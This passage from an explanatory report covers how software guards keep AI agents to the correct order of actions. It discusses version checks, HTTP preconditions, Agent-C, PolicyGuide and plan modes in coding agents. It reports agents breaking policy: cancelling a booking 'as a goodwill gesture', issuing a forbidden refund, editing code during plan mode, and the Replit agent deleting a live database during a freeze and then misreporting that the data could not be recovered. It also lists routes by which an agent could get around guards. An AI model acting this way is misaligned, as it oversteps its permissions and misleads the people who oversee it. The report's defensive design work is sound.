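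Agents with opposite goals are harder to deal with. If A keeps scheduling a deletion and B keeps cancelling it, each call may be valid, and the API can't check which agent is right. The company could require a person's approval to schedule a cancelled deletion again.

### When the data change after the check

Suppose an agent receives a token for version 58 of a volume at 14:00. At 14:01 an application saves a new order to the volume, which is now at version 59, and at 14:02 the agent calls `schedule_delete`. The backup is intact and the token is genuine, but the backup doesn't contain the new order. The server compares the token's version with the volume's current version and refuses the call because they differ.

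Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on the check. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the problem in 66 tasks for agents in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings. They judged 56 of the tasks vulnerable, based on their own reading of the correct sequences of calls.

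They also tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught just 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. The third defence combined a risky pair into a single tool, so the model no longer ran between the two calls. This cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

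A shorter gap makes an accidental change less likely. If changes arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance of one during a gap of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 2.8% for 1.70 seconds and 0.12% for 0.07 seconds. An attacker who can choose the moment may still succeed. Combining tools also helps little when the first step is copying a large disk, which may take several minutes. Comparing versions works for a gap of any length because it detects the change afterwards.

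The problem can even arise within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that control a web browser, where the page may change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. On a page that lists a company's volumes, the click could land on the wrong volume. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that found only two papers on this class of problem, reports that researchers have shown this race condition to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents. The volume service's token also helps here, because the server accepts it only for the volume it was issued for.

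The server also has a small gap between comparing the versions and recording the deletion. To close it, `schedule_delete` first makes the volume read-only and waits for unfinished writes to complete. It then compares the versions and records the deletion if they match. Otherwise, it refuses the request and allows writes again. The volume has to stay read-only while the deletion is pending, or an application could save data on the third day that `purge` would destroy on the seventh. Jurkovikj has a similar rule for servers that accept a request and carry it out later. Such a server must change its record before it replies, keep the version fixed until the change happens, or check the version again when it makes the change.

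This guard makes busy volumes hard to delete. If the volume changes once an hour on average and ten minutes pass between copying and scheduling, the chance that nothing changes in that time is e^(−1/6), or about 85%. With one change a minute, it is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Someone will have to stop the application first, which is probably what the company would want if the volume is in use. A forgotten program that updates a log file every minute would also block the deletion, so when the API refuses, it should report that something is still writing to the volume.

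### Preconditions on the web

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most web APIs use, has had a version check of this kind for decades. A server can label the current version of a page or record with an ETag. To change the record, a program sends the label back in the `If-Match` field, and the server makes the change only if the label is still current. This prevents the "lost update" problem, in which two people edit the same article at the same time and the second to save unknowingly erases the first one's work.

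Servers can report several kinds of failure with standard status codes, and each has a rough equivalent in the volume service.

| Status code | Meaning | Example in the volume service |
|---|---|---|
| 409 Conflict | The request conflicts with the current state | `delete_backup` while a deletion is pending |
| 412 Precondition Failed | The caller sent a condition, and it is false | `schedule_delete` with a token for an older version |
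| 428 Precondition Required | The caller sent no condition, and the server insists on one | `schedule_delete` without a token |

Ibuildings (2013), a web development firm, recommends 412 over 409 for an outdated ETag because 412 identifies the cause, while 409 is broader. After a 412, an agent should check what has changed, while after a 428 it has to find out how to obtain the missing condition.

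Without 428, the version check is optional. If a program leaves out `If-Match`, the server may carry out the request without checking the version. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defined 428 so that a server could refuse such requests. It recommends that the refusal explain how to resubmit the request, and its example suggests trying `If-Match`. An older program that doesn't recognise 428 treats it as a general error, so it still handles the request as failed.

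Not every server supports these conditions. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) requires a server that receives `If-Match` to evaluate it before carrying out the request. Kistler (2025) asked on the mailing list of the group that maintains HTTP whether this rule applied to every server. A reply in the same discussion, quoted by Strauss (2025), explained that a rule about processing a field binds only servers that support the field. An agent that sends `If-Match` to a server that ignores it has no protection, and the response may not reveal this. The server's owner has to test the check by sending an outdated label and confirming that the server refuses the request.

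`If-Match` alone would also be too weak for deleting a volume, because it shows only that the caller knows the current version. Servers often help a caller get that version. *412 Precondition Failed*, a guide for programmers, describes how a caller can receive the current record with the refusal, which saves a separate request. An agent could take the new label from the refusal and resend the deletion without making a new backup. Jurkovikj forbids programs to retry this way, but that rule depends on the caller following it. The volume service prevents such a retry by requiring a token, which the server issues only after verifying a backup of the version being deleted.

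### Other routes to the same effect

The company can put the guard in the harness, on the server, or in a proxy, a program that passes requests from the harness to the server. The choice depends on whether an agent could destroy the same data by a route that avoids the guard.

| Place | Requests it can check | Routes around it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool calls from the agents it runs | A script, a shell or another harness with the same password |
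| Proxy | Requests that pass through it | A direct connection to the server |
| Server | All requests to its API | Administrators' tools, scheduled jobs or direct access to the database |

Lim and colleagues tested a gate placed next to the agent rather than in the bank's own software. It worked there because the agent had no other way to change an account. A coding agent with a shell usually does have other ways, since it can write a short script that sends requests directly to the server.

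A proxy is useful when the company rents its storage and can't change the server. AWS, for example, doesn't check for a backup before deleting a volume. The company can give permission to delete volumes only to the proxy, so that AWS rejects deletion requests sent directly by agents. An agent that can read the proxy's password can still bypass the proxy.

A guard on the server covers the most routes, but only if every part of the system uses it. Jurkovikj requires the same version check for all software that can change the protected data, including background programs, scheduled jobs and administrators' interfaces. Without this check, a nightly job that deletes old volumes directly from the database would bypass the table of states.

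To find other ways the agent could destroy data, the company has to work backward from the loss, because the operation that causes it may have a harmless name. For example, a customer can set AWS to delete a volume automatically when the virtual server using it is terminated, or permanently shut down. An agent that has no permission to delete volumes might therefore destroy one by terminating the server. It could also overwrite the files from inside the server, or delete the key that decrypts them. The company has to guard these operations too, or withhold them from the agent.

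## Is refusing out-of-order calls better than telling the agent the order?

Guards take time to build and maintain, so a company may wonder whether a clear written procedure would work as well. Complete agent systems usually differ in several ways, so comparing them can't settle the question. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the model and the tasks the same and varied only how the agent received the record of completed steps.

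### Four ways to use the same record

In the main test, the agent manages a procurement project for a scripted user. A brief lists the steps (10 in the version described here), their prerequisites, and the rule that the agent performs each step once unless the user orders a redo. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the prerequisites of others. Some of the messages are traps, in which the user asks for two steps too early, brings up two finished steps again, and asks about the cancelled one.

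To perform a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and the number of the current request. A program compares these lines with the correct ones, and the agent succeeds only if it completes the project without making any of six errors.

| Error | What the agent does | Can a refusal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to redo it | Yes |
| Superseded | Performs a cancelled step | Yes |
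| Premature | Performs a step before its prerequisites | Yes |
| Unrequested | Performs a different step from the one requested | Only if the software also checks the request |
| Omission | Fails to perform a step that is due | No |
| Refused redo | Declines a redo that the user ordered | No |

The simplest version gives the agent only the brief and the conversation. The second adds an accurate checklist to every message. In the third, a separate call to the same model works out which step the user means, and the software adds an instruction about it, such as that the step is done and the agent should not repeat it. The fourth gives the same instruction but also refuses any line that would perform a finished, cancelled or blocked step, so comparing it with the third shows what refusing adds to telling.

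Each figure in the table is the share of 128 projects completed without error. Qwen3-235B is a large open model from 2025, and Qwen3.6-35B is a smaller, newer one.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and refusal | 98% | 95% | 98% |

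The checklist's weak result is surprising because the checklist was always correct. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 points where the user had mentioned a finished step again, and had Qwen3-235B generate a new reply at each. The model repeated the step 52 times, and 42 of those replies never mentioned that it was already done. Instead, the model confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed. When the model replied several times at each point, it repeated the step in 21% of replies with no help, 10% with the checklist and 1% with an instruction about that step. The same instruction was less effective in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the conversation, where the rate was 9%.

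The 98% in the bottom row mostly measures whether the gate's record is correct, not how well the agents perform. A simple script that tries every step the user mentions scores 99% behind the same gate, because the gate refuses the wrong ones.

Part of the gap between telling the agent the order and refusing out-of-order calls also comes from the scoring. An agent sometimes quotes a step's code and request number while declining to perform it, and the main scoring counts this as performing the step. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting such quotations, Qwen3-235B's score with instructions alone rose to 90%, and the difference from its score with out-of-order calls refused was no longer statistically significant.

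A version with real tools avoids this problem because mentioning a tool doesn't run it. Over 50 projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% with the conversation only, 62% with the checklist, 96% with instructions and 98% with refusals. The gate never refused a call, so nearly all of the improvement came from the instructions. Qwen3.6-35B scored 88% both with and without refusals. When the user asked for a blocked step, it sometimes performed the missing prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed these calls because they were in the correct order. A stricter gate that also refused steps the user hadn't asked for raised the score to 96%.

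Reasoning before each reply also narrows the differences, as the middle column of the table shows. For a strong enough model, one sentence in the brief may be enough. With only the conversation to go on, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 projects when the brief didn't say that each step should happen once, and all 32 when it did. The sample is small, and a perfect score on 32 projects is compatible with a true success rate of about 89%.

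If the software refuses a call, it should tell the agent at once. The gate in the main test reported a refusal only with the user's next message. By then, Qwen3.6-35B had already replied as though the work was done after 70 of 86 refusals. Reporting the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false replies.

### How often the agent would break the rule

Most other evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, which are collections of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A program then checks whether the records are correct. τ-bench covers a shop and an airline, and τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose customers have to carry out some actions on their own devices.

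Under the airline's policy, the agent has to check the cancellation rules because the booking system does not. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B translate the policy into 16 rules that software could check before each change to a booking. They then ran 50 tasks twice in each of four versions, all with the full policy in the agent's prompt.

| Version | Successful runs | Rule-breaking changes in 100 runs |
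|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| First attempt refused, identical repeat allowed | 49% | 8 |
| Every attempt refused | 54% | 0 |

Refusing every attempt raised success by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). The last three versions have success rates too close to rank, but they differ more clearly in the number of rule-breaking changes. In the third version, the agent sometimes repeated a refused call because the simulated customer insisted. In one case it acknowledged that the reservation didn't meet the policy but wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture."

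The same gate made no measurable difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 73% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. This model rarely broke a rule that the gate could check. It usually got details wrong, such as the flight or payment method in an otherwise permitted change.

A simple formula describes the effect. Let *f* be the share of runs in which the unguarded agent breaks a rule that the guard can check, *r* the share of those runs that the guard turns from failure into success, and *w* the share of all runs that would have succeeded but fail because of the guard. The change in the success rate is

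Δ = *fr* − *w*

For Qwen3-235B, *f* was 0.24 and Δ was 0.15, so if the guard spoiled no runs, it rescued roughly 63% of the runs it could have helped. For Qwen3.6-35B, *f* was 0.035, so even a perfect guard could have added only 3.5 percentage points.

A gate can be worthwhile even when Δ is close to zero. Qwen3.6-35B made seven rule-breaking changes in 200 runs without the gate and none with it. If each had been a mistaken deletion costing $100,000, the gate would have saved $700,000 while barely affecting the success rate.

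In part of the bank experiment by Lim and colleagues, written procedures in the prompt also helped most where agents often broke the rule. They cut the share of tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed something before verifying the customer's identity from 41.7% to 15.6%, but its success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The procedures made no significant difference to violations in the seven of ten test conditions where the agent already rarely broke the rule.

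### Agent-C and the meaning of 100%

A gate can also catch a bad call while the model is still producing it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does this. Developers write its rules in a small formal language, and the most useful kind for enforcing order is the "before" rule. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to return a digital camera. Before the agent can look up the order, it must have successfully identified the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer.

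For the volume service, the equivalent rule would be

∀*t*: call(*t*) = `schedule_delete`(*v*) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: call(*t*′) = `verify_backup`(*v*) and it succeeded

This means that a volume is deleted only after its backup has been successfully verified.

Agent-C keeps a list of the agent's calls, their arguments and their results. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C looks up any stored facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order. It translates the rules, the list and the proposed call into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If they can, Agent-C lets the call go ahead. Otherwise, the call would break a rule, so Agent-C discards it before it reaches the tool.

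The model then has to produce something else. With an open model, Agent-C can return to the point where the model began naming the tool and generate again from there. Closed models don't expose enough of the generation process for this, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt, which uses more tokens. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C stops retrying and records an error message for the model to read at the next step.

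Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards on τ-bench. AgentSpec lets developers write rules for when to check, what to check and what to do about a violation. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent follows a policy written in English. Across the open models, agents followed the rules in 38% of cases with no guard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Two closed models also reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks.

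| Model | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed tasks within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The 100% score measures compliance with the same rules that Agent-C enforces, so it is a weaker result than it looks. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows satisfies those rules, so a lower score would have pointed to a fault in the software. If a developer forgets a rule or translates it badly, an agent can break the company's policy and still score 100%.

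The task results are more informative, since a guard that blocks everything would also comply perfectly. On the shop tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% with no guard, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also follows the policy, so some of the improvement comes from preventing violations that would have failed the task. Agent-C did better than the alternatives in almost all comparisons.

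Kamath and colleagues also give an example of an instruction failing when a customer pushed against it. The agent's prompt included the shop's policy, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

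The API's version check catches outdated backups, which the "before" rule for the volume service misses. Once an agent has verified a backup, it satisfies the rule permanently, however much the data change afterwards. A developer could add a condition that compares the versions, because Agent-C's rules can refer to stored facts. But Agent-C assumes that no other process changes those facts while it is working, so the server should still make the final comparison.

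### When the last call is too late to check

A check on `schedule_delete` comes in time because an agent that forgets the backup loses no data until the deletion. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *POLICYGUIDE* that many procedures aren't like this. When a telecom agent troubleshoots a customer's device, the policy requires it to diagnose the fault, give an instruction and then check the result. The agent can give the wrong instruction without changing any company record, so a guard on record-changing calls never runs. If such a call comes later, refusing it won't undo what the customer has already done.

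Kang and colleagues make this precise. A checker that makes no mistakes and that the agent can't override keeps a procedure in order if and only if it runs before every action by which the agent could first depart from the procedure. A guard on deletions meets this condition if deleting too early is the only departure that matters.

For other procedures, they built PolicyGuide. Beforehand, GPT-5.4 turns the company's policy into a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a possible next step. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second language model starts from the last recorded position on the graph and moves forward to the first step that the conversation doesn't show to be complete. It then tells the agent to do that step.

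PolicyGuide also has a gate, but it is only advisory. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the call and the second model explains what is missing. The gate then switches off until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the explanation can repeat the call successfully.

The main results use pass^4, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same researchers, checks only calls that change records. All three versions used GPT-5.4.

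| τ²-bench tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Mean | 41.6% | 46.2% | 61.6% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is on the telecom tasks. On the shop tasks, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom policy's requirements involve the order of steps, compared with less than 5% for the other two policies.

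This looks like strong evidence for telling the agent the order rather than refusing out-of-order calls, but the benefit depends on how the agent is told. When Kang and colleagues removed the second model and put the whole workflow graph in the agent's own prompt, pass^4 on 40 telecom tasks was 32.5%, compared with 25.0% with no help and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. On 40 shop tasks, putting the graph in the prompt reduced pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%. As in the procurement projects, an agent makes better use of one relevant instruction at the right moment than of a full description that it has to interpret itself.

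PolicyGuard still did better at its narrower job, with a pass^4 of 100% on the airline tasks where the agent should refuse the customer's request, compared with 91.7% for PolicyGuide. A company can use both methods by guiding the agent through the conversation and putting a binding guard on the calls that can do lasting damage. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation in model fees, and its guidance may matter less for some models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^4 on the airline tasks was 72% with no guard and 78% with either system.

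### When the guard is wrong

A wrong instruction or refusal can stop an agent that would otherwise have done the right thing. In the procurement test, the software has to work out which step each message refers to. It made no mistakes on 64 projects with the original wording. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the software got about 2.4% of them wrong, mostly by confusing "the major equipment acquisition" with a different equipment purchase. One error spoils a project, so success fell from 100% to 78% with refusals and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. Agents given only the conversation did no worse than before, because they understood the new wording.

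Errors in the record do just as much harm. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's record, an average of 0.8 errors per project reduced success from 98% to 72%, and 6.5 errors reduced it to 6%.

The damage is greatest when the guard has to make a harder judgement than the agent does. PM-Bench takes an agent through a simulated week of 80 short scenes, with 81 tasks to carry out when they become due. Some are due at a set time, and others when the agent notices a cue in a scene or looks up hidden information. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed tasks and wrongly chosen ones. Each score is an average over four runs of the same week, so the results may not hold for other scenarios.

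| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record of tasks and their conditions shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction when the software judges a task due | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Refusal unless the software judges the task due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Refusal only of finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For Qwen3.6-35B, the software identified only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate that relied on the software's assessments refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. Showing the agent the record and letting it decide worked best for this model.

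The phase-based bank agent that Lim and colleagues tested had a similar fault, because its guard depended on guessing which phase the conversation was in. The guard significantly reduced success on four of five models, by 14 to 27 percentage points, even when the agents had all the documents they needed. When DeepSeek-v4-Flash had to search for documents, the guarded agent made unauthorised changes in six tasks where the unguarded agent had made none.

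The guard on `schedule_delete` requires much less interpretation. The call names the operation and the volume, and the server can look up the state, the version and the backup. Because the guard interprets so little, it can't check whether the user wanted to delete `vol-7` or `vol-8`. A company that asks a language model to judge this, and refuses deletions based on its answer, takes on the risk that PM-Bench illustrates. It would be safer to show the user the volume's name and contents and ask for confirmation.

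A guard that checks only facts can still have the wrong rules, especially if a language model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues tested their airline rules by replaying 49 changes from the benchmark's correct solutions, and the rules blocked none of them. When they had the policy translated into rules again, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. The company can run the same test on the volume service by replaying past deletions that were correct, along with some that should fail, before letting the guard refuse real calls.

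## What do plan modes in coding agents enforce?

Most coding agents have a built-in interlock called plan mode, in which the agent may read a project and propose changes but is not supposed to make any. The user reviews the proposal and then lets the agent make the changes. This workflow is a state machine with two states, planning and executing, and the agent may edit files only in the second.

Coding agents vary a good deal in how strictly their software enforces this. The table compares four widely used ones and is based mainly on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, Cursor's *Plan Mode* and *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (2026), a post by Google employees Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin.

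| Agent | As of | Blocked while planning | Kind of block | Who ends the phase | Does the approved plan limit later actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 23 September 2026 | Edits to source files, and shell commands that fail a review | Refusal by the harness, but only an instruction in some sessions | The user | No |
| Codex | 26 May 2026 | Actions that change the project | Apparently an instruction; a separate read-only setting uses an operating-system sandbox | The user | Apparently not |
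| Cursor | 11 August 2026 | Not specified | Apparently an instruction | The user, by clicking a button | Apparently not |
| Gemini CLI | 11 March 2026 | Changes to any file except the agent's own plans | Only certain tools may run | The user | Apparently not |

### Instructions, missing tools and sandboxes

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) examined how Claude Code handled planning in December 2025. Armin Ronacher found that the editing tool was still available in plan mode, partly because the agent used it to write the plan. He had assumed that the harness made the agent's tools read-only. Entering plan mode added a short instruction not to make any other edits, and the harness repeatedly reminded the model of this. As far as he could tell, nothing else enforced the rule.

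Anthropic now describes Claude Code's plan mode as blocking edits until the user approves a plan, except in sessions started with a setting that lets users bypass almost all permission checks. In those sessions, the harness still instructs the model not to edit during planning, but it carries out any edit or shell command the model attempts, with a few exceptions such as deleting critical folders. Ronacher may have seen this behavior because he habitually gave the agent every permission, or Anthropic may have changed the software since.

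The exception could affect many people, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Some of those users may never use plan mode, but for those who do, it is a soft constraint, which they can't tell from its name.

Shell commands are harder to classify than edits, because a single command can read a file, rewrite it or delete it. Claude Code freely runs commands on a built-in read-only list. In most other cases, a second model reviews the command and allows or blocks it. If that model isn't available, Claude Code prompts the user. The harness enforces the result, but what counts as harmless partly depends on a model's judgement.

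OpenAI's Codex separates planning from permissions. The `/plan` command switches the conversation to plan mode, while `/permissions` sets what Codex may do without asking and has a read-only option. *plan prompt (#9975)*, a copy of a change to Codex's source code, contains the instruction the model receives in plan mode. The model may run commands that help it plan but must not perform "mutating" actions. If the user asks it to carry out the work, it should treat this as a request to plan it.

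The read-only setting is stronger because the operating system enforces it, so any attempt by the model to edit a file fails. OpenAI recommends this setting to users who want to plan without making changes. In the ordinary automatic setting, Codex may edit anything in its working directory, so the sandbox apparently wouldn't stop a model that ignored the planning prompt. A user who wants the planning phase enforced needs to select both plan mode and the read-only setting.

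Cursor's plan mode shows how a planning instruction can fail. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a thread on the company's forum about a February 2026 version, a user asked for a change to the plan and the agent changed the code instead. A Cursor employee replied that this was a known issue across different models and that plan mode "doesn't reliably follow its read-only limits", especially in long conversations. In another thread, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a second employee recommended starting a new chat because the constraint is more reliable there.

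One would expect this from an instruction, since everything else in the model's context also affects what the model does. In a third thread, *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark jumps over Plan mode*, a Cursor employee suggested adding another instruction, a file with a rule in capitals that the agent must never edit in plan mode. The employee said that this made the problem less frequent but didn't fix the cause. Cursor may have fixed it since then, but the company's description of plan mode in August still didn't list any operations that the software blocks.

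In plan mode, Gemini CLI restricts the agent to a subset of its tools. Kipruto and colleagues write that the agent can search the code and read documentation but can't modify any file except its own plans. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks any tool the designer forgot about.

The list also has to cover tools from outside the product. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes another coding agent as of December 2025. Its plan mode removes the tools for editing files and running terminal commands, but the agent can still use every tool from servers connected through the Model Context Protocol. If a company connected its volume service this way, an agent in this "read-only" phase could call `schedule_delete`. The harness can't rely on the protocol's read-only labels, since they are only hints.

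AgentScope's *Plan mode* (as of September 2026) describes a stricter design for agents that developers build with the AgentScope toolkit. While planning, the agent can use only read-only tools and four others, most of which manage the plan. The harness immediately rejects any other call and tells the model that plan mode was the reason. The developer can also allow the shell, which would weaken the block.

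### How the phase ends

An interlock also depends on what moves it to the next state. In Claude Code, the user chooses from a menu, and asking the agent in conversation to change modes has no effect. AgentScope likewise requires a person's confirmation, so the model can't start executing on its own. (An agent that could approve its own plan would have no real interlock.)

Ordinary language is a less dependable trigger. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a Cursor user discussing a heading for the plan document replied "let's use it", and the agent took this as permission to carry out the whole plan. Another user answered "Yes" when the model asked about running the plan, and a Cursor employee thought this had probably triggered execution even though Cursor was still in plan mode. Cursor has a button for starting the work, but in these cases the agent apparently started without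 anyone clicking it.

Gemini CLI accepts a typed request to "exit plan mode", according to *Plan mode*, a copy of Google's documentation. The agent has a tool called `exit_plan_mode`, which another copy of the documentation says presents the finished plan for the user's approval. If the typed request only leads to this approval step, a model that misunderstands the conversation and calls the tool too early can't end plan mode on its own, because the user still has to approve the plan.

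### What approval tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to retire `vol-7`. In plan mode, the agent looks at the volumes and proposes to back up `vol-7`, verify the copy and schedule the deletion. The user approves. The agent then confuses two identifiers and starts the same procedure on `vol-8`.

Plan mode does nothing to prevent this. Let *P* be the approved plan and *a* an action that the agent attempts later. Leaving aside any other permission checks, the guard is

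allow(*a*) ⇔ approved(*P*)

The action *a* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so approving one plan allows every later action. A guard that held the agent to its plan would need a second condition:

allow(*a*) ⇔ approved(*P*) and *a* ∈ *P*

Approving a plan can reduce the checks on what the agent does next. In Claude Code, the first option on the approval menu normally switches the session to auto mode, in which the agent edits project files without asking. If the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, that option removes nearly all further prompts. One click therefore accepts the plan and permits much more than the plan describes. Users can instead choose to approve each edit separately.

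In auto mode, a reviewing model is supposed to block actions that exceed the user's request, along with a list of dangerous ones such as mass deletion in cloud storage. But this relies on the model's judgement of whether an action fits the request, and most edits inside the project skip the review.

Users do seem to pay attention when asked to approve a plan. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code often means asking for a revision, since the menu's third option is to keep planning and say what to change. A plan also arrives once per task and describes something the user cares about, whereas requests to run single commands arrive constantly. Plan approval looks much less like a formality than the fireman's signature at Quintinshill, although the figures don't show that users caught the right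 problems.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, a HashiCorp program that creates and changes cloud infrastructure, can limit its changes to an approved plan. An engineer writes files describing the servers, disks and networks that should exist. The command `terraform plan -out=changes` compares this description with what exists and saves a list of the changes needed, such as creating one server and destroying one volume. After a person has reviewed the list, `terraform apply changes` makes those changes instead of generating a new list.

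Some details can't be known in advance, such as the identifier the cloud provider will give a new disk. Terraform marks these as unknown in the plan and fills them in later. If a value the plan did specify turns out differently, Terraform reports an error.

Terraform also checks that the plan isn't out of date. It keeps a record of the infrastructure, called the state, with a serial number that rises when the record changes. Suppose an engineer saves a plan when the serial number is 112, and a colleague then applies a different change, which raises it to 113. When the engineer tries to apply the saved plan, Terraform rejects it as stale. The full condition is roughly

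allow(*a*) ⇔ approved(*P*) and *a* ∈ *P* and serial number now = serial number in *P*

The last part works like the version in the volume service's token, but it is slightly weaker because Terraform checks its record of the infrastructure rather than the infrastructure itself. If the colleague deletes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays at 112 and Terraform accepts the plan. The problem may not show up until an operation fails.

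Coding agents can't easily check actions against a plan the way Terraform can. Terraform's plan is a list of operations calculated by a program, so it is simple to check whether an action is on it. In Claude Code, as Ronacher found, the plan is a text file with no further structure. If the plan includes "clean up the old storage", neither a program nor a person can be certain whether that covers deleting `vol-7`.

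There is also a good reason for the looseness, since agents, like programmers, discover things as they work. A test may fail because of a file the plan doesn't mention, and an agent restricted to the files in the plan would have to stop and ask. If that happened often, users would probably start approving the requests without reading them, as they seem to do with individual permissions. When an agent departs from the user's intention, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This is sensible for code, which is easy to restore from an earlier version, but it doesn't help with a destroyed volume.

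A company could limit enforcement of the plan to actions that are hard to undo. When the user approves the plan for `vol-7`, the harness could save a short list of permitted destructive calls, here only `schedule_delete` on `vol-7`. The agent could still read and edit freely, but a call to delete `vol-8` would need the user's approval. The list would work like the signed cart in Google's payment protocol. The user should see the list itself when approving, since a model could make a mistake when converting the plan's text into permitted calls.

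*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that connects the plan to the later work more closely than the coding agents do. Its agents run engineering simulations, such as how a part deforms under load. An engineer approves a plan that gives every step an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. The agent tries each step on a temporary copy of the model and commits it only after checking that the step runs and that the result matches the plan. The agent does these checks itself, so they aren't independent enforcement of the kind Terraform provides.

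### Reading a file before editing it

Some coding agents have a smaller interlock that applies to each file. Claude Code's editing tool blocks changes to an existing file if the agent hasn't read it during the conversation, or if the file has changed since the agent read it, perhaps because the user was editing at the same time. The tool returns an instruction to read the file, and the edit can go ahead once the agent has done so.

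The first check stops an agent from changing a file based on what such files usually contain. The second prevents the agent from overwriting someone else's work, much as an ETag does on the web. The editing tool adds a logical constraint, because the agent has to supply the exact text to be replaced. If it has invented that text, the tool finds no match and makes no change.

This guard is better defined than plan mode's. The harness itself delivered the file's contents, so it doesn't need anyone's claim that the agent read them, and it checks the same file the agent is about to change. Complying takes very little effort, like pressing the brake before shifting out of Park.

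The check still can't establish that the model understood or considered what it read. The agent may also be able to bypass the check by rewriting the file with a shell command instead of the editing tool. This depends on the permissions for shell commands, so those permissions and the editing tool's rules have to be consistent.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for customers, announced a planning-only mode after the agent deleted a user's live database in July 2025. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, was building an application and had declared a freeze, telling the agent not to make any more changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's report that month. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it.

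The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Lemkin complained publicly that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was separating development databases from those used by live applications, and was working on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without putting their project at risk.

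Replit now describes its Plan mode as read-only, with no changes to code until the customer approves the plan and the agent starts building. Such a mode makes a freeze a state of the software, so it doesn't depend on the agent keeping track of an instruction. But it would have protected Lemkin's data only if he had been using it at the time, and if it blocked database commands as well as code edits.

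Separating the databases is the more important change for preventing this accident. If the agent can reach only a development copy while it builds, a mistaken command can't destroy the live data, regardless of the mode the customer has chosen or what the plan contains.

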